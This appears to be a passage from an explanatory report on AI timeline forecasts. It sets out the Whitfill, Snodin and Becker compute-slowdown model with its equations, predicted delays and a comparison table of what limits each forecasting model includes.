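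Tadepalli (2026) raises a different objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. The November update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. In the AI Futures Model, a superhuman AI researcher reaches that level through more AI research. People who expect a longer wait usually argue that AI will need data from other fields, which takes time to collect. METR measured how fast one company improves its models, so its report doesn't address how long that would take. Tadepalli finds this kind of bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

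### A forecast tied to compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach to the AI Futures Model. It assumes that experiment compute drives algorithmic progress and that neither human nor AI labor constrains it, so AI researchers can't set off a software intelligence explosion in the model.

In their equations, A is the quality of algorithms, E is experiment compute, and C is training compute:

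- time horizon = F(A × C)
- dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The second is the economists' equation for crowded research, with experiment compute in place of researchers, so the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. For that rate to stay constant, β times the growth of A has to equal λ times the growth of E:

growth of A = (λ / β) × growth of E

If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon grows in proportion to total research compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon, so a doubling time of seven months would become 14 months.

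This step also requires that a given percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens the time horizon by a fixed percentage. To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The relation was close to a straight line on a log scale over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though it flattened somewhat at the top. They consider the result consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it covers only two families.

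The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. It predicts that AI will succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a month in 2033 instead of 2029. It predicts 80% reliability on tasks of that length seven years later than a simple extension of the trend would. More demanding milestones are delayed further because more of the progress toward them happens after compute growth has slowed.

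Much of this delay could come from the long lead times for data centers and chip factories, but the model takes a spending path as given and doesn't represent construction. If laboratories build faster than OpenAI projected, the delay shrinks. Whitfill and colleagues offer a web tool that converts any path of future compute into a path for the time horizon.

The model also leaves out the time it takes to turn compute into a finished system. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their theory assumes instantaneous transitions, and that training an AI system would by itself cause some delay. A constant training delay would shift the whole path without changing its growth rate, so it matters little when progress is steady. For example, four more months would be a small addition to a four-year delay.

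The assumption about labor matters much more. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research is evidence against it, unless extra chips for experiments explain most of the acceleration. Whitfill and colleagues outline a version of the model that adds human researchers as a second input. If staff and compute grow at similar rates, this version gives the same result as the main model. If AI multiplies research labor while compute growth slows, the main model forecasts too long a delay.

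### Which limits do the models include?

The table shows how each model treats the four limits. "Adjusted by judgment" means the forecasters accounted for a limit by choosing a speed-up or correcting a result. "Building only" means the model limits how fast chips or investment can grow, or assumes a slower path of growth, but leaves out how long organizations take to learn to use AI.

| Model | Run length | Sequential research | Testing and release | Organizational learning |
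|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Anchors (2020) | Absent | Absent, except in the fixed rate of algorithmic progress | Absent | Absent |
| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | Adjusted by judgment | Modelled as a penalty for crowded research | Adjusted by judgment | Building only, and up to a year of adoption left out by definition |
| GATE (2025) | Absent | Absent, apart from limited compute for experiments | Absent | Building only |
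| *AI 2027* (2025) | Absent during takeoff | Adjusted by judgment, within the multiplier | Absent | Absent |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Absent | Modelled as a penalty for crowded research | Absent | Building only |
| AI Futures Model, August and November 2026 | Modelled | Modelled as a penalty for crowded research, plus Halstead's judgment | Avoidable delays left out by definition | Building only |
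| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Absent | Modelled only as diminishing returns to experiment compute | Absent | Building only |
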